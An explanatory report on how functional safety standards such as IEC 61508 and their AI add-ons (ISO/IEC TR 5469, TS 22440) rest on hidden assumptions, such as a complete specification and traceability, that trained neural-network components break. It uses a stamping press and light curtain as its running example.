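# Hidden assumptions in safety standards that learned components break

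## What safety standards require and how they count failures

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must act correctly to keep people from harm. Its central standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. Committees have since derived standards for cars, process plants and industrial machinery from it. These standards were written for systems that engineers specify, programmers code and someone tests, and that then stay unchanged. Machine-learning components get their behaviour from data instead, and when a manufacturer puts one in a car or a robot, some of the standards' requirements turn out to rest on unstated assumptions. Committees are now adding AI standards to the existing ones, and developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability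 of their time) have begun to borrow some of the same methods.

### A press and a light curtain

The die of a hand-fed metal-stamping press comes down hard enough to crush fingers, so the manufacturer fits a light curtain across the opening. The curtain has a column of infrared emitters on one side and a column of receivers on the other. If a hand breaks any of the beams, a controller cuts the power to the press and applies a brake.

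Safety engineers describe this with fixed terms from IEC 61508. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical reprint of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, also defines them. The moving die is a hazard, a potential source of harm. A hand under the falling die is a hazardous event. Risk is the probability of the harm combined with its severity. Stopping the press when a beam breaks is the safety function. It brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, for that specific hazardous event. Here that state is a stationary press with its power off.

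Functional safety covers only active protection of this kind. IEC (2004), a short guide to the standard, gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor in the windings that switches the motor off is functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because nothing has to act. Good practice under IEC 61508 is to design the hazard out if possible, then to add guards and protective devices such as light curtains, and to rely on information for the user last.

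Before designing a safety function, people must decide what it does and how sure they need to be that it will do it. The IEC guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When the cover lifts by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second, and the function must reach "SIL 2", a grade of dependability explained below. The grade depends on how bad the injury could be (a bruise, or an amputated hand) and on how often the operator lifts the cover. A light curtain on a press requires the same two decisions. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in a fifth of a second, so if the press takes that long to stop, the curtain must stand at least 40 centimetres from the die.

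### The life cycle and the V-model

IEC 61508 organises its requirements along a life cycle of sixteen phases, from first concept to scrapping, which Lundteigen (2026) sets out for engineering students in *Functional Safety*. In rough outline, people who know the press would carry out a hazard analysis to work out what could go wrong, how often and how badly. They would compare the risk with what the company, the authorities or society will accept. The difference is the risk reduction they need, which gives them the overall safety requirements. They would then allocate that reduction by deciding how much each protective measure has to supply (a fixed fence might supply some of it and the curtain the rest). They would specify and design the curtain's electronics and software only after this allocation.

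Verification happens at every step, when somebody compares the step's output with what the previous step called for. Validation comes near the end, on the installed machine. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes verification, which checks whether people built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system.

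Change control lasts the longest, since a plant may run its safety systems for 10 to 30 years. Anyone who wants to change a system in that time has to assess the change first, and may have to go back to an earlier phase. In Lundteigen's examples, a change as small as a new threshold value or a replacement sensor with a different measuring range can reopen the hazard analysis.

Software has its own life cycle within the larger one, and engineers draw it as a letter V. The left side runs down from the software safety requirements through the architecture and system design to the design of each module. Coding is at the bottom. The right side runs up through tests of the individual modules, the modules joined together, the complete software, and finally the software against its safety requirements, so each level of testing checks the software against the description at the same level. Each step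 down the left side makes the previous description more concrete. In Lundteigen's example, a requirement that the software shut down a reactor on high pressure is restated two levels lower in terms of a named pressure sensor on channel 5 of a particular input card.

All this paperwork is meant to let an assessor trace a piece of the finished software back to the hazard it is supposed to control. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) say in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that a safety argument depends on this traceability.

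### Four levels of dependability

The grade in the blade example is a safety integrity level, or SIL. There are four, and each belongs to a safety function, not to a device as a whole. For functions that run continuously, or that have to act about once a year or more, IEC 61508 ties each level to a band of dangerous failures per hour:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per failure |
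|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Only dangerous failures count against the band. A light curtain that stops the press for no reason has also failed, but safely, so that failure does not count.

Some safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant, act less than once a year. For these, the standard measures failure as the probability that the function fails when needed. This ranges from between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at SIL 1 to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at SIL 4. In Lundteigen's example, a function with a failure probability of 0.005 fails once in 200 demands, so with one demand a year it leads to one hazardous event in 200 years.

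The scale stops at 10⁻⁹ per hour because the committee considered that the limit of what complex programmable systems could achieve. Nobody may claim a lower rate for a single safety system. Some industries exclude even SIL 4 as unrealistic, although railway signalling relies on it.

### Numbers for hardware, techniques for software

How does a manufacturer show that a system falls inside its band? For hardware, largely by calculation. A relay contact welds shut or a sensor drifts at some moment nobody can predict, but over thousands of relays the failures come at a fairly steady rate. These are random hardware failures. Suppose a shutdown valve fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, that the failure stays invisible until someone tests the valve, and that someone tests it once a year (8,760 hours). A valve that fails during the year will, on average, have been broken for half of it by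 the time of the test. The average chance of finding it broken is therefore the failure rate times half the test interval:

2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.009

That is just inside SIL 2 for a function that seldom acts. Testing twice a year halves the figure. Lundteigen points out that more frequent testing only compensates for the valve's lack of reliability and does not make the valve itself more reliable.

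Software does not wear out. If a programmer types "greater than" where the design called for "greater than or equal to", every copy of the program contains the error from the start and fails whenever the two values are equal. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure. Such a failure follows deterministically from a definite cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like will remove it. Hardware can also have systematic failures, for instance from a bad circuit design. It is much less clear whether a learned component's mistakes count as systematic failures.

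Until the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays, which engineers could understand and check. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems at all. Software was harder to inspect, its faults could lie dormant for years, and it was easy to break because it was easy to change. IEC 61508 came out of the effort to find conditions under which programmable electronics would be acceptable.

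For software, those conditions mostly take the form of tables that list techniques down the side and the four levels across the top, with a code in each cell. According to LDRA, which makes software testing tools, the codes stand for highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation either way, and not recommended. A strongly typed programming language, which lets the compiler catch many mistakes about what kind of value a variable holds, is highly recommended at every level. Automated checking for error-prone parts of a language has no recommendation either way at SIL 1 and 2 but is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. ABB, a maker of industrial controllers, also restricts how its customers write safety programs. It allows one graphical language for safety functions up to SIL 3 and another only up to SIL 2, and it allows no loops in safety programs written as text.

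The IEC committee links failure rates to lists of techniques in the introduction to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the second edition of IEC 61508. The committee acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows a manufacturer to claim the target failure rate for a safety function if the manufacturer has met every requirement in the standard. It kept this provision almost word for word in the 2025 draft of the third edition, which has the same title. A SIL 3 claim for a piece of software is therefore largely a claim about how people made it.

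Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, thinks this is a serious weakness, because users care about the product and nobody has reliably shown that following the listed methods makes it good. Ladkin imagines a summer intern who writes a system's requirements and design in formal logic and uses a theorem prover to show that the design meets the requirements. In a sense, the company has now used "formal methods", as the tables recommend for critical software. But the intern may have misread the requirements, or the product's design may differ from the one in the proof, and the table entry would look the same.

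The committee nevertheless had a good reason not to simply ask for measurements. If failures come at a constant rate, a tester needs about 3 × 10⁸ hours (some 34,000 years) without a dangerous failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Ladkin accepts that practical statistical testing cannot provide this assurance, and wants the standard to require rigorous demonstrations about the software itself, from requirements down to the bytes on the processor. Assessors judge the development process when neither measurement nor proof is available.

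### Standards for cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Its Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run from A, the least strict, to D, and its software part specifies 75 techniques in tables much like those of IEC 61508. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, comes from a separate tradition. It sets objectives that the developer must satisfy with evidence, and more objectives apply as the consequences of a failure get worse.

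ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions. ISO 21448 was written to address harm that a car can cause when every part works as designed, such as when a camera system fails to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. This subject is called safety of the intended functionality. Of the three standards, only ISO 21448 deals directly with limits on performance.

### Safety cases

A manufacturer who has followed one of these standards still has to convince others, usually with a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. For the press, the top claim might be that a trained operator can feed it by hand without unacceptable risk. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the curtain detects anything as thick as a finger, that the press always stops before a hand can reach the die, and that the controller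 meets SIL 3. Each of these would be backed by evidence from test records, failure-rate calculations and code reviews.

IEC 61508 does not require a safety case. The 2025 draft mentions safety cases in a note, as one way of showing conformity. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, relies on them much more, and the National Academies describe its method as a chain of justification in which evidence and reasoning must support each claim. A safety case is useful because a reader who doubts its conclusion can look for the claim that fails to support it.

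### How a learned component is made

Suppose the manufacturer wants to replace the light curtain with a camera and a program that recognises hands. No programmer can write down what a hand looks like in every glove and every light, so the manufacturer's engineers collect many thousands of images of the press opening, and people label each one "hand" or "no hand". These labelled images are the training data.

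The program is a neural network, which can be treated here as a very long formula. It takes in the brightness of each pixel and produces a number between 0 and 1, which is read as the likelihood that a hand is present. The formula contains perhaps millions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random, so the first answers are worthless. A training program measures how far the answers are from the labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this until the error stops falling. The engineers then test the network on labelled images kept out of training to estimate how often it will be wrong.

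After that they usually fix the weights and install the network on the machine, where it only computes answers for new images, a stage engineers call inference. Some systems keep learning in use, but the analysis of AI in safety functions in ISO/IEC TR 5469 assumes that learning takes place only during development, except where the AI cannot affect the safety function. Salay and colleagues also distinguish programmed components, which somebody implements in a programming language, even with the help of a code generator, from machine-learning components, which are trained models. This report calls the second kind "learned components". Part of a learned component is still ordinary software, since a reviewer can read the code that multiplies the weights. But the weights determine whether the press stops, and a reviewer who reads them sees only a list of numbers.

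A network learns whatever features separate its training examples, and these may not be the ones the engineers intended. The National Academies mention a network for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Practically every trained model also makes some errors. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a network that misjudges one image in 10,000 would be wrong about eleven times an hour. Most of those errors would do no harm, because there is usually no hand near the die, and errors on neighbouring images tend to come together, so the figure does not convert directly into a rate of dangerous failures. Still, eleven errors an hour is far above 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, the upper limit for SIL 1.

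Labelled examples are only one way to train a program. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, for example in a simulator, and a formula scores the results. Frontier models first train on huge quantities of text, with the next word as the label, and then go through several kinds of further training. In every case, people choose the data, the scoring and the shape of the network, and training produces the behaviour.

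### What makes an assumption hidden

Lundteigen interprets the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in safety functions. The 2025 draft of the third edition brings some kinds of AI into scope if the developer also meets the requirements of an add-on standard, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Voting on the new text closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's 2026 listing. Much of what the 2010 edition requires, along with its unstated assumptions, will therefore apply to components it was not written for.

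In this report, an assumption is hidden if a requirement works only when the assumption is true and no clause requires anyone to check it. Many assumptions are not hidden. For example, the light curtain protects the worker only if the press stops in time, but this is well known, and the assessors' checklist that Lundteigen reproduces includes a question about whether anyone has calculated the response time.

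Salay and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Spanfelner and others, note that on the left side of the V, ISO 26262 assumes people have fully specified how each component behaves. An assessor will ask whether a specification is complete, which is a sensible question for the light curtain because a beam is either broken or not. With conventional components, there was rarely any reason to ask whether a complete specification *could* exist. With the camera there is, because nobody can write out in full what counts as a hand. An assessor can still tick off the requirement to verify the camera against its specification, but meeting that requirement no longer provides the assurance it was meant to provide.

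When people extend a standard to learned components, or borrow its methods for frontier models, they can treat such an assumption in three ways. They can *replace* it with a new requirement. For example, a committee might stop asking for a complete specification of the behaviour and ask instead for a specification of the training data, with a measure of how well the data cover the conditions of use. They can *restate* it, which means keeping the old requirement and stating openly what has to be true for that requirement to work. Or they can *carry it over*, which means keeping the requirement and leaving the assumption unstated. Restating an assumption gives an assessor something to dispute, though it does not make the assumption true. When an assumption is carried over, a developer can comply with every clause, and neither the developer nor the assessor will have had any occasion to notice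 that the assumption is false.

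## How AI add-on standards take over assumptions from the standards beneath them

A committee extending IEC 61508 to machine learning has good reason to reuse its vocabulary, life cycle and long catalogue of techniques, since assessors already know them. But the new standard then inherits the old one's assumptions. Because no clause states these assumptions, reviewers of the draft have no specific text to challenge.

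### How assumptions get in

A standard takes over another's assumptions most directly through its normative references, a list near the front of other documents whose content counts as part of its own requirements. One line in that list can bring in hundreds of pages. The list in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, includes only a vocabulary of AI terms and omits IEC 61508. TR 5469 is also a technical report, which describes practice and cannot require anything. ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers the same ground and will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's project entry for Part 1, developers are to use Part 1 together with whichever functional safety standards apply to their product. Where TS 22440 doesn't cover a subject, the older clause presumably applies unchanged, along with its assumptions.

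Definitions can also carry assumptions from one standard into another. Of the 17 terms that TR 5469 defines, 12 come from the vocabulary part of IEC 61508. One of them is "systematic failure", which links a failure deterministically to a cause. Few reviewers look for engineering assumptions in a glossary, but anyone who adopts this one has partly decided how to classify a network's wrong answers.

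A life cycle can also carry assumptions. TR 5469 considers it reasonable to start from the traditional safety life cycle and adapt it, and reproduces the diagram from IEC 61508. An annex then matches each phase of IEC 61508 with processes from ISO/IEC 5338, a standard for the life cycle of AI systems. Most of the matches make sense. But ISO/IEC 5338 has a continuous validation process, meant to keep checking a model after it has gone into use, and the annex matches it with the system validation that IEC 61508 schedules during development, before installation. The annex matches the phase for operation, maintenance and repair with only an operation process and a maintenance process. TR 5469 recommends monitoring in service elsewhere, but the IEC 61508 diagram has no phase for validation that continues during use.

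The clause on control measures in TR 5469 opens with the view that "architectural design principles for safe systems are not changed by machine learning". In the rest of the sentence, the committee restates part of what it inherits by acknowledging new difficulties in defining and guaranteeing how learned components fail. But the sentence still takes over every familiar design principle at once, including the use of duplicates, which protect against a failure only if they do not all fail together.

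Finally, a committee can limit a standard's scope and leave a risk to another document. One worked example in TR 5469 is a warehouse robot whose cameras feed a neural network. The network estimates the distance to everything in view, and ordinary software then checks for obstacles and stops the motor. Only the network and its output are in scope, because existing standards cover the rest. The example also assumes that the robot's safety functions are independent of each other and that its navigation software is isolated from them. The traffic-sign recognition use case that BSI, the British standards body, prepared for ISO/PAS 8800 also excludes hardware and platform faults.

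Limiting a standard's scope is sensible, since no document can cover everything, but some failures involve both what the standard covers and what it leaves out. A memory fault that changes one of a network's weights is a hardware fault, but only someone who studies the network can tell whether it will now fail to detect a hand. TR 5469 suggests deliberately altering individual weights to find out, but an analysis that excludes hardware would leave out that test.

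### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

TR 5469 classifies AI by how well existing standards can deal with it and by what it does in or near a safety function.

Technology belongs to Class I if developers can build and review it with existing functional safety standards. This includes a simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand, and a trained model simple enough for engineers to analyse and verify after training. Technology belongs to Class II if existing standards cover it only partly but additional requirements and methods can be identified to cover the rest, and to Class III if they can't. Each element of a product has its own class. In a neural network, for example, the C++ libraries that multiply the weights are Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

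There are six usage levels. The examples in this table apply them to the metal-stamping press:

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A camera network that stops the press when it detects a hand |
| A2 | In the safety system, but makes no such decisions | A program that diagnoses ageing receivers in the light curtain |
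| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates the stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A feeding program that changes how often hands enter the opening |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | A parts counter on its own computer |

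TR 5469 combines the two scales in a grid. Class I technology at any level can follow existing standards, as can technology of any class at level D. Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs an "appropriate set of requirements". The committee knew of no such set for Class III technology at those levels when it published the report.

The five levels from A1 to C therefore all get the same entry. A network that stops the press and a tool that suggests test cases both need "an appropriate set of requirements", and according to a footnote, developers have to work out the set for each level themselves. For Class II, they are supposed to start from the risk-reduction concepts of the existing standards and add considerations from the literature that the report reviews. Both worked examples are at level A1, so they don't show how much less would be enough at level C.

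The examples show how analysts place a component in Class II. One example is a neural network that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images. The analysts list properties the network should have, starting with "specifiability" (how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image), and look for methods that address each. For specifiability, they propose specifying the data, including which weather and kinds of road the images must cover and how people must label them. Two people label every image, and a third relabels a random tenth. Because the analysts could find such methods, they put the network in Class II.

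This is a promising way to replace an old requirement, since it asks for something a developer can produce. But Class II technology is supposed to achieve the necessary risk reduction, and nothing in the example connects double labelling with a failure rate or an integrity level. An analyst who can fill in the table has grounds for choosing Class II over Class III, even though there is no threshold for how well the methods have to work.

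### What happens to Class III

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it cannot ban Class III technology, but it leaves the developer of a Class III component with few options. If someone finds suitable methods, the component moves to Class II. Alternatively, the developer can separate the component from the safety function so thoroughly that it counts as level D, but safety then depends entirely on the separation. Level C does not solve the problem, because AI at that level is outside the safety function but can still affect it. For example, a robot controller that learned its movements by trial and error might make a conventional light curtain trip ten times as often. If the controller is Class III, the grid offers no suitable methods for it. However, one passage on statistical evaluation mentions the "justification for Class II and Class III AI technologies", which is hard to reconcile with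 the grid.

The drafts of the third edition of IEC 61508 adopt the classes but are inconsistent about Class III. The scope of draft Part 1, which contains the general requirements, includes Class I, and Class II if the developer also meets the requirements of TS 22440, but omits Class III. The scope of draft Part 3, which covers software, includes all three classes, and a note refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details. As the drafts stand, a Class III network could fall under the software requirements but not the general ones. The committee may have reconciled the two parts before the final vote.

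In a note in the draft of Part 1, IEC allows the concept of a safety integrity level (SIL) to apply to hardware that runs algorithms of any class, including Class III. Taken literally, this is reasonable, because a processor's rate of random failures does not depend on whether its program was written or trained. But a manufacturer could then truthfully describe a Class III network as running on SIL 3 hardware, even though that figure would cover only the processor and not how often the network fails to detect a hand. According to another note in the same draft, the standard provides no final SIL statement for part of a safety function, and a buyer would have to read both notes to see how little the label covers.

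### The row-by-row review in Annex A

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables in the software part of IEC 61508 (2010 edition) and comments on whether each technique suits AI. It is the most detailed published record of which techniques a committee thought it could keep. The annex has 152 rows, counting techniques separately when they share a comment, and some techniques appear in more than one table.

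| Verdict on the technique | Rows |
|---|---|
| Applicable or appropriate | 93 |
| Difficult, or applicable only in part | 44 |
| Possible in principle, or left open | 12 |
| Under review | 2 |
| Not appropriate | 1 |

Most of the 93 positive verdicts are just the sentence "Applicable to AI technology elements as well" or a close variant. The 44 mixed verdicts are more informative. Most distinguish the trained models from software that is the same in every application, such as the libraries for multiplying weights. Rules for writing code, for example, suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the models.

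The single rejection, of stateless design, is odd. In a stateless design, a program's behaviour depends as little as possible on what happened earlier. The committee does not say why this is inappropriate, and many networks judge each camera image separately, which makes them about as stateless as software can be.

A note at the start of the annex restricts it to Class I elements, and the committee offers it as an example. Given these limits, the 93 positive verdicts are neither troubling nor very informative. An element is in Class I because existing standards suit it, so the techniques in those standards will mostly suit it too.

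However, some of the comments are about trained models, which the committee elsewhere expects to fall into Class II or III, not Class I. In the row on diverse monitoring, the committee suggests using several deep neural networks that solve the same problem and vote on the answer. In the rows on the size and complexity of modules, it proposes limits on the number of nodes, connections or layers, since deep networks typically have no branching statements to count. In another row, it asks how anyone could define every case of a pedestrian, such as a person in a wheelchair. A developer who looks in the annex for guidance on a Class II network will find plenty, and the note that excludes the network is easy to miss.

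Traceability is an example of what can go wrong. Fourteen rows concern it, and all but the one with the pedestrian in the wheelchair have the verdict "applicable". That verdict is correct for a library of matrix routines, but TR 5469 itself contradicts it for trained networks. Its passage on simplifying networks says that even reduced networks are too large for anyone to understand what each parameter contributes to meeting a requirement. Salay and colleagues considered traceability essential to a safety argument, so it matters which of the two passages a developer reads.

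A smaller example is the decision table, which lists every combination of conditions and the action for each. A table for a light curtain with eight beams, each either clear or broken, needs 256 rows, and all but one of them end in "stop". A table for an image of only 20 by 20 pixels, each either black or white, would need about 10¹²⁰ rows. Annex A twice lists decision tables as "applicable". This is true for the logic around a network but absurd for the network itself, and neither entry distinguishes between the two.

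In rows like these, the committee has carried the assumption over. In many of the 44 mixed verdicts, it has restated the assumption, saying openly that a technique works for the code but not for the model. The alternatives it offers are mostly in other parts of the report.

### Which standards are in force

Most of the standards that are supposed to fill these gaps are still drafts. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed in November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists the new Part 1 as in development. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, predicts publication in early 2027 on its *Standards Development* page, although some of the page's earlier dates are wrong. The 2010 edition remains current until the new one is published.

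The new edition will add little about AI itself. Part 1 uses the technology classes to clarify the scope and refers readers to outside guidance. In the foreword to the 2025 draft of Part 3, IEC limits all requirements on the use of AI to such references. None of the ten entries in IEC's (2026) summary of changes to Part 3 mentions AI. A separate annex will give guidance on "data driven systems", but its headings in the 2025 draft are about configurable parameters, such as those a user might set when installing a controller. The committee has in effect kept its software requirements unchanged for learned components and left everything specific to those components to the add-on standard.

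The add-on, TS 22440, is not ready either. DIN lists Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project that began in February 2025. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application, on 11 April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 appears first, it will permit Class II technology on condition that developers meet requirements that are still unpublished.

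Carmakers have had a document to work with for longer, since December 2024, when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in the safety-related electronics of production road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional standard that a committee can issue faster than a full one. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so it can inherit assumptions from both.

In aviation, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard, designated ARP6983 and ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

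The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before installation and do not change afterwards. It will exclude components more critical than Design Assurance Level C. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, downwards, and C is for failures that would significantly reduce safety margins. The first issue will also exclude information security and human factors, and will leave reinforcement learning to a later issue.

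This joint committee, which began work in 2019, first wrote a statement of concerns that compared machine learning with what the existing aviation standards assume: that engineers work from requirements, that humans design software other humans can understand, and that source code traces back to functions. It then limited the new standard to the learned part and the data processing around it, and left the system-level standards unchanged. Making this comparison is a better way to find hidden assumptions than asking whether each old technique still applies, but it does not catch them all. In the same presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE keep the old view of software by treating an installed model as "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, yet on the same slide they equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some error.

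### Standards that start from an argument

Some methods start with a claim that the product is safe, rather than with the old techniques, and identify what would have to be true for the claim to hold.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, takes this approach to autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, including machine learning, but allows developers to choose their engineering techniques. If a listed topic does not apply, the developer generally has to explain why.

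AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, is narrower. It takes a developer through six stages, from defining the learned component's role in safety to putting it into service, and each stage has a template for part of the safety argument. At the data stage, for instance, the developer has to argue, with evidence, that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, all of which the older standards let developers leave unstated. But AMLAS starts from safety requirements that a conventional process has already allocated to the component, so it relies on the old life cycle for everything before that point.

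The Overarching Properties are a more radical proposal, which the FAA and NASA are considering as another way to show compliance for software that existing aviation standards cannot handle. The developer argues that a product has three properties, instead of meeting a list of objectives. *Intent* means that the written requirements capture what people want from the product. *Correctness* means that the product meets those requirements. *Innocuity* means that anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

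In the FAA-sponsored *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried this on a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre line of the runway after touchdown. The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. For each camera, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading, and the flight management system steers accordingly. The team assigned the system level A to test the arguments under the strictest conditions.

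Innocuity was the hardest property to establish. In ordinary code, a reviewer can find a routine that no requirement asks for and delete it. Nobody can point to the part of a neural network that no requirement asked for. The team therefore used a different premise: analysts identify every way in which the learned component could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and a requirement must deal with each one. If the component cannot deal with it, the equipment that receives its output has to. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure when the three position estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. (If all three are wrong in the same way, it will notice nothing.)

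Paul and colleagues conclude from this premise that no part of the component can lead to an unacceptable outcome. This follows only if the analysts' list is complete. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for systems in real-world environments.

The footnote is a fair example of how an argument-based method can make a hidden assumption explicit. IEC 61508's tables have no row for "the analysts have thought of everything", but this is a premise of the innocuity argument, so an assessor who doubts it can challenge it directly. Writing the assumption down does not make it true, and the team prescribes no procedure for showing that any of its premises holds. Its list of unsolved problems includes how to quantify a network's probability of failure, as engineers do for sensors, and how to test whether a data set represents a complicated environment. A developer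 would need to solve both before arguing seriously for a level A system.

The method also depends on the older standards. Paul and colleagues apply the three properties to the learned component and rely on DO-178C and its companion standards to cover the conventional parts. They make assumptions about the equipment on either side of the network, for example that other people will verify the preparation of the camera images separately. This scope limit again leaves a risk for others to handle, although here Paul and colleagues list what they are leaving.

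### Why committees build on the old base

Starting from the existing standards still makes sense because most of a machine with a learned component is conventional, and much of the safety work comes before anyone decides how to build the component. Replacing the press's light curtain with a camera does not change the die, the hand, the severity of the injury or the dependability that the safety function needs. The TR 5469 committee likewise holds that the required level of safety does not depend on whether a system uses AI. If it did, a manufacturer could lower the requirement by changing the technology.

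Existing standards also set a minimum, because a developer who has to follow a table of techniques must at least do something about each entry. A developer who only has to argue that a system is safe can argue badly, and the assessor then has to be able to notice. Ladkin's summer intern showed how little a table entry can prove, but a well-written safety case can also prove little, and far more assessors have experience with IEC 61508 than with arguments about training data.

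Regulators have mostly accepted this reasoning. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the FAA with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The FAA wants applicants to work within the existing framework and use new methods only where the old ones are clearly insufficient. EASA has written more new guidance in advance, and took comments until 12 August 2026 on a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper. But it also keeps the V-model, adding a second V beneath it for data management and training to form a W. It will at first exclude learned components at levels A and B. This restriction is a reasonable response to assumptions that nobody has fully identified, because it limits the damage they can do.

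The FAA's approach has already produced an agreement with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer. Collins used a small neural network to replace the heavy computation behind a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company chose this function because little could go wrong when the pilot makes the final decision. Collins documented the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA approved a way for that evidence to satisfy the existing rules. The case is encouraging, but about as favourable as they come. The network imitates an algorithm that engineers already had, so they can presumably work out the correct output for any input, whereas no such algorithm exists for recognising a hand under a press.

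## The assumption that required behaviour can be specified in advance

Developers of conventional safety systems write a specification of what a system must do before they build it, and most checks in the base standards compare something with that specification.

### From a hazard to a line of code

In the IEC 61508 life cycle, hazard analysis comes first, and Part 3 calls for software safety requirements before anyone designs the program. Ladkin and Sieker (2014), in *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*, defend this order, although they accept that requirements and design inevitably get mixed up in most software projects. Software does harm only through the equipment it controls, so safety analysts can describe the harm to be prevented without mentioning software, for example "the die must not come down while a hand is under it". Somebody then has to translate that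 sentence into the program's vocabulary, such as "if input 3 is low, switch off output 1", and record the translation in the software safety requirements.

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, requires developers to document these links in both directions, from system requirements through two levels of software requirements to the source code, and from requirements to tests. Following the links down shows whether developers missed a requirement, and following them up shows whether every piece of code serves one. Some requirements don't come from the level above. For example, a designer might decide to read a sensor 50 times a second when no higher-level requirement mentions a rate. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the developer has to send it to the people doing the safety assessment because they haven't seen it.

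The specification also determines what counts as a failure. Under IEC 61508, a unit fails when it can no longer do what is required, or when it operates in any way other than as required. If the requirement was wrong, the standard treats this as a human mistake in the specification, which somebody can find and correct.

Even for conventional software, nobody could be sure that a specification was complete. Ladkin and Sieker point out that their own argument needs a complete list of hazards, and that people can only check completeness against criteria they have chosen. They also cite work on the mode logic of an aircraft's flight guidance system. The engineers expected its written requirements to be complete and consistent, but had to change virtually every one after translating them into formal logic and checking them against a model of the system. But they could make those corrections because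 modes, buttons and switches have exact definitions.

### What training puts in place of a requirement

A neural network that detects hands in camera images learns the rule connecting "hand" with pixel values during training, so nobody writes that rule. According to TR 5469, the choice of training data and the loss function (the formula that scores how far the network's answers are from the labels) together replace the formal specification. There are then no individual statements to trace, because what the developer wanted is implicit in a large collection of images.

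A training set and a loss function are poor substitutes for a written specification. The rule "stop whenever a beam is broken" covers every future case, including those nobody thought of, whereas a training set covers only the cases in it. If one training image in 1,000 shows a hand and the loss function treats all errors alike, a network that always answers "no hand" is right 99.9% of the time but never stops the press. The engineers can give missed hands more weight, but they then have to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one missed hand. That number is effectively a safety requirement, and IEC 61508's software tables have no row for it.

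Engineers also cannot work on one requirement at a time. In conventional design, they usually keep protective measures from interfering with each other so that they can test each one separately. TR 5469 warns that training data do not allow this. If engineers add images of gloved hands to deal with one hazard, training adjusts the same weights that detect bare hands and may make that detection worse.

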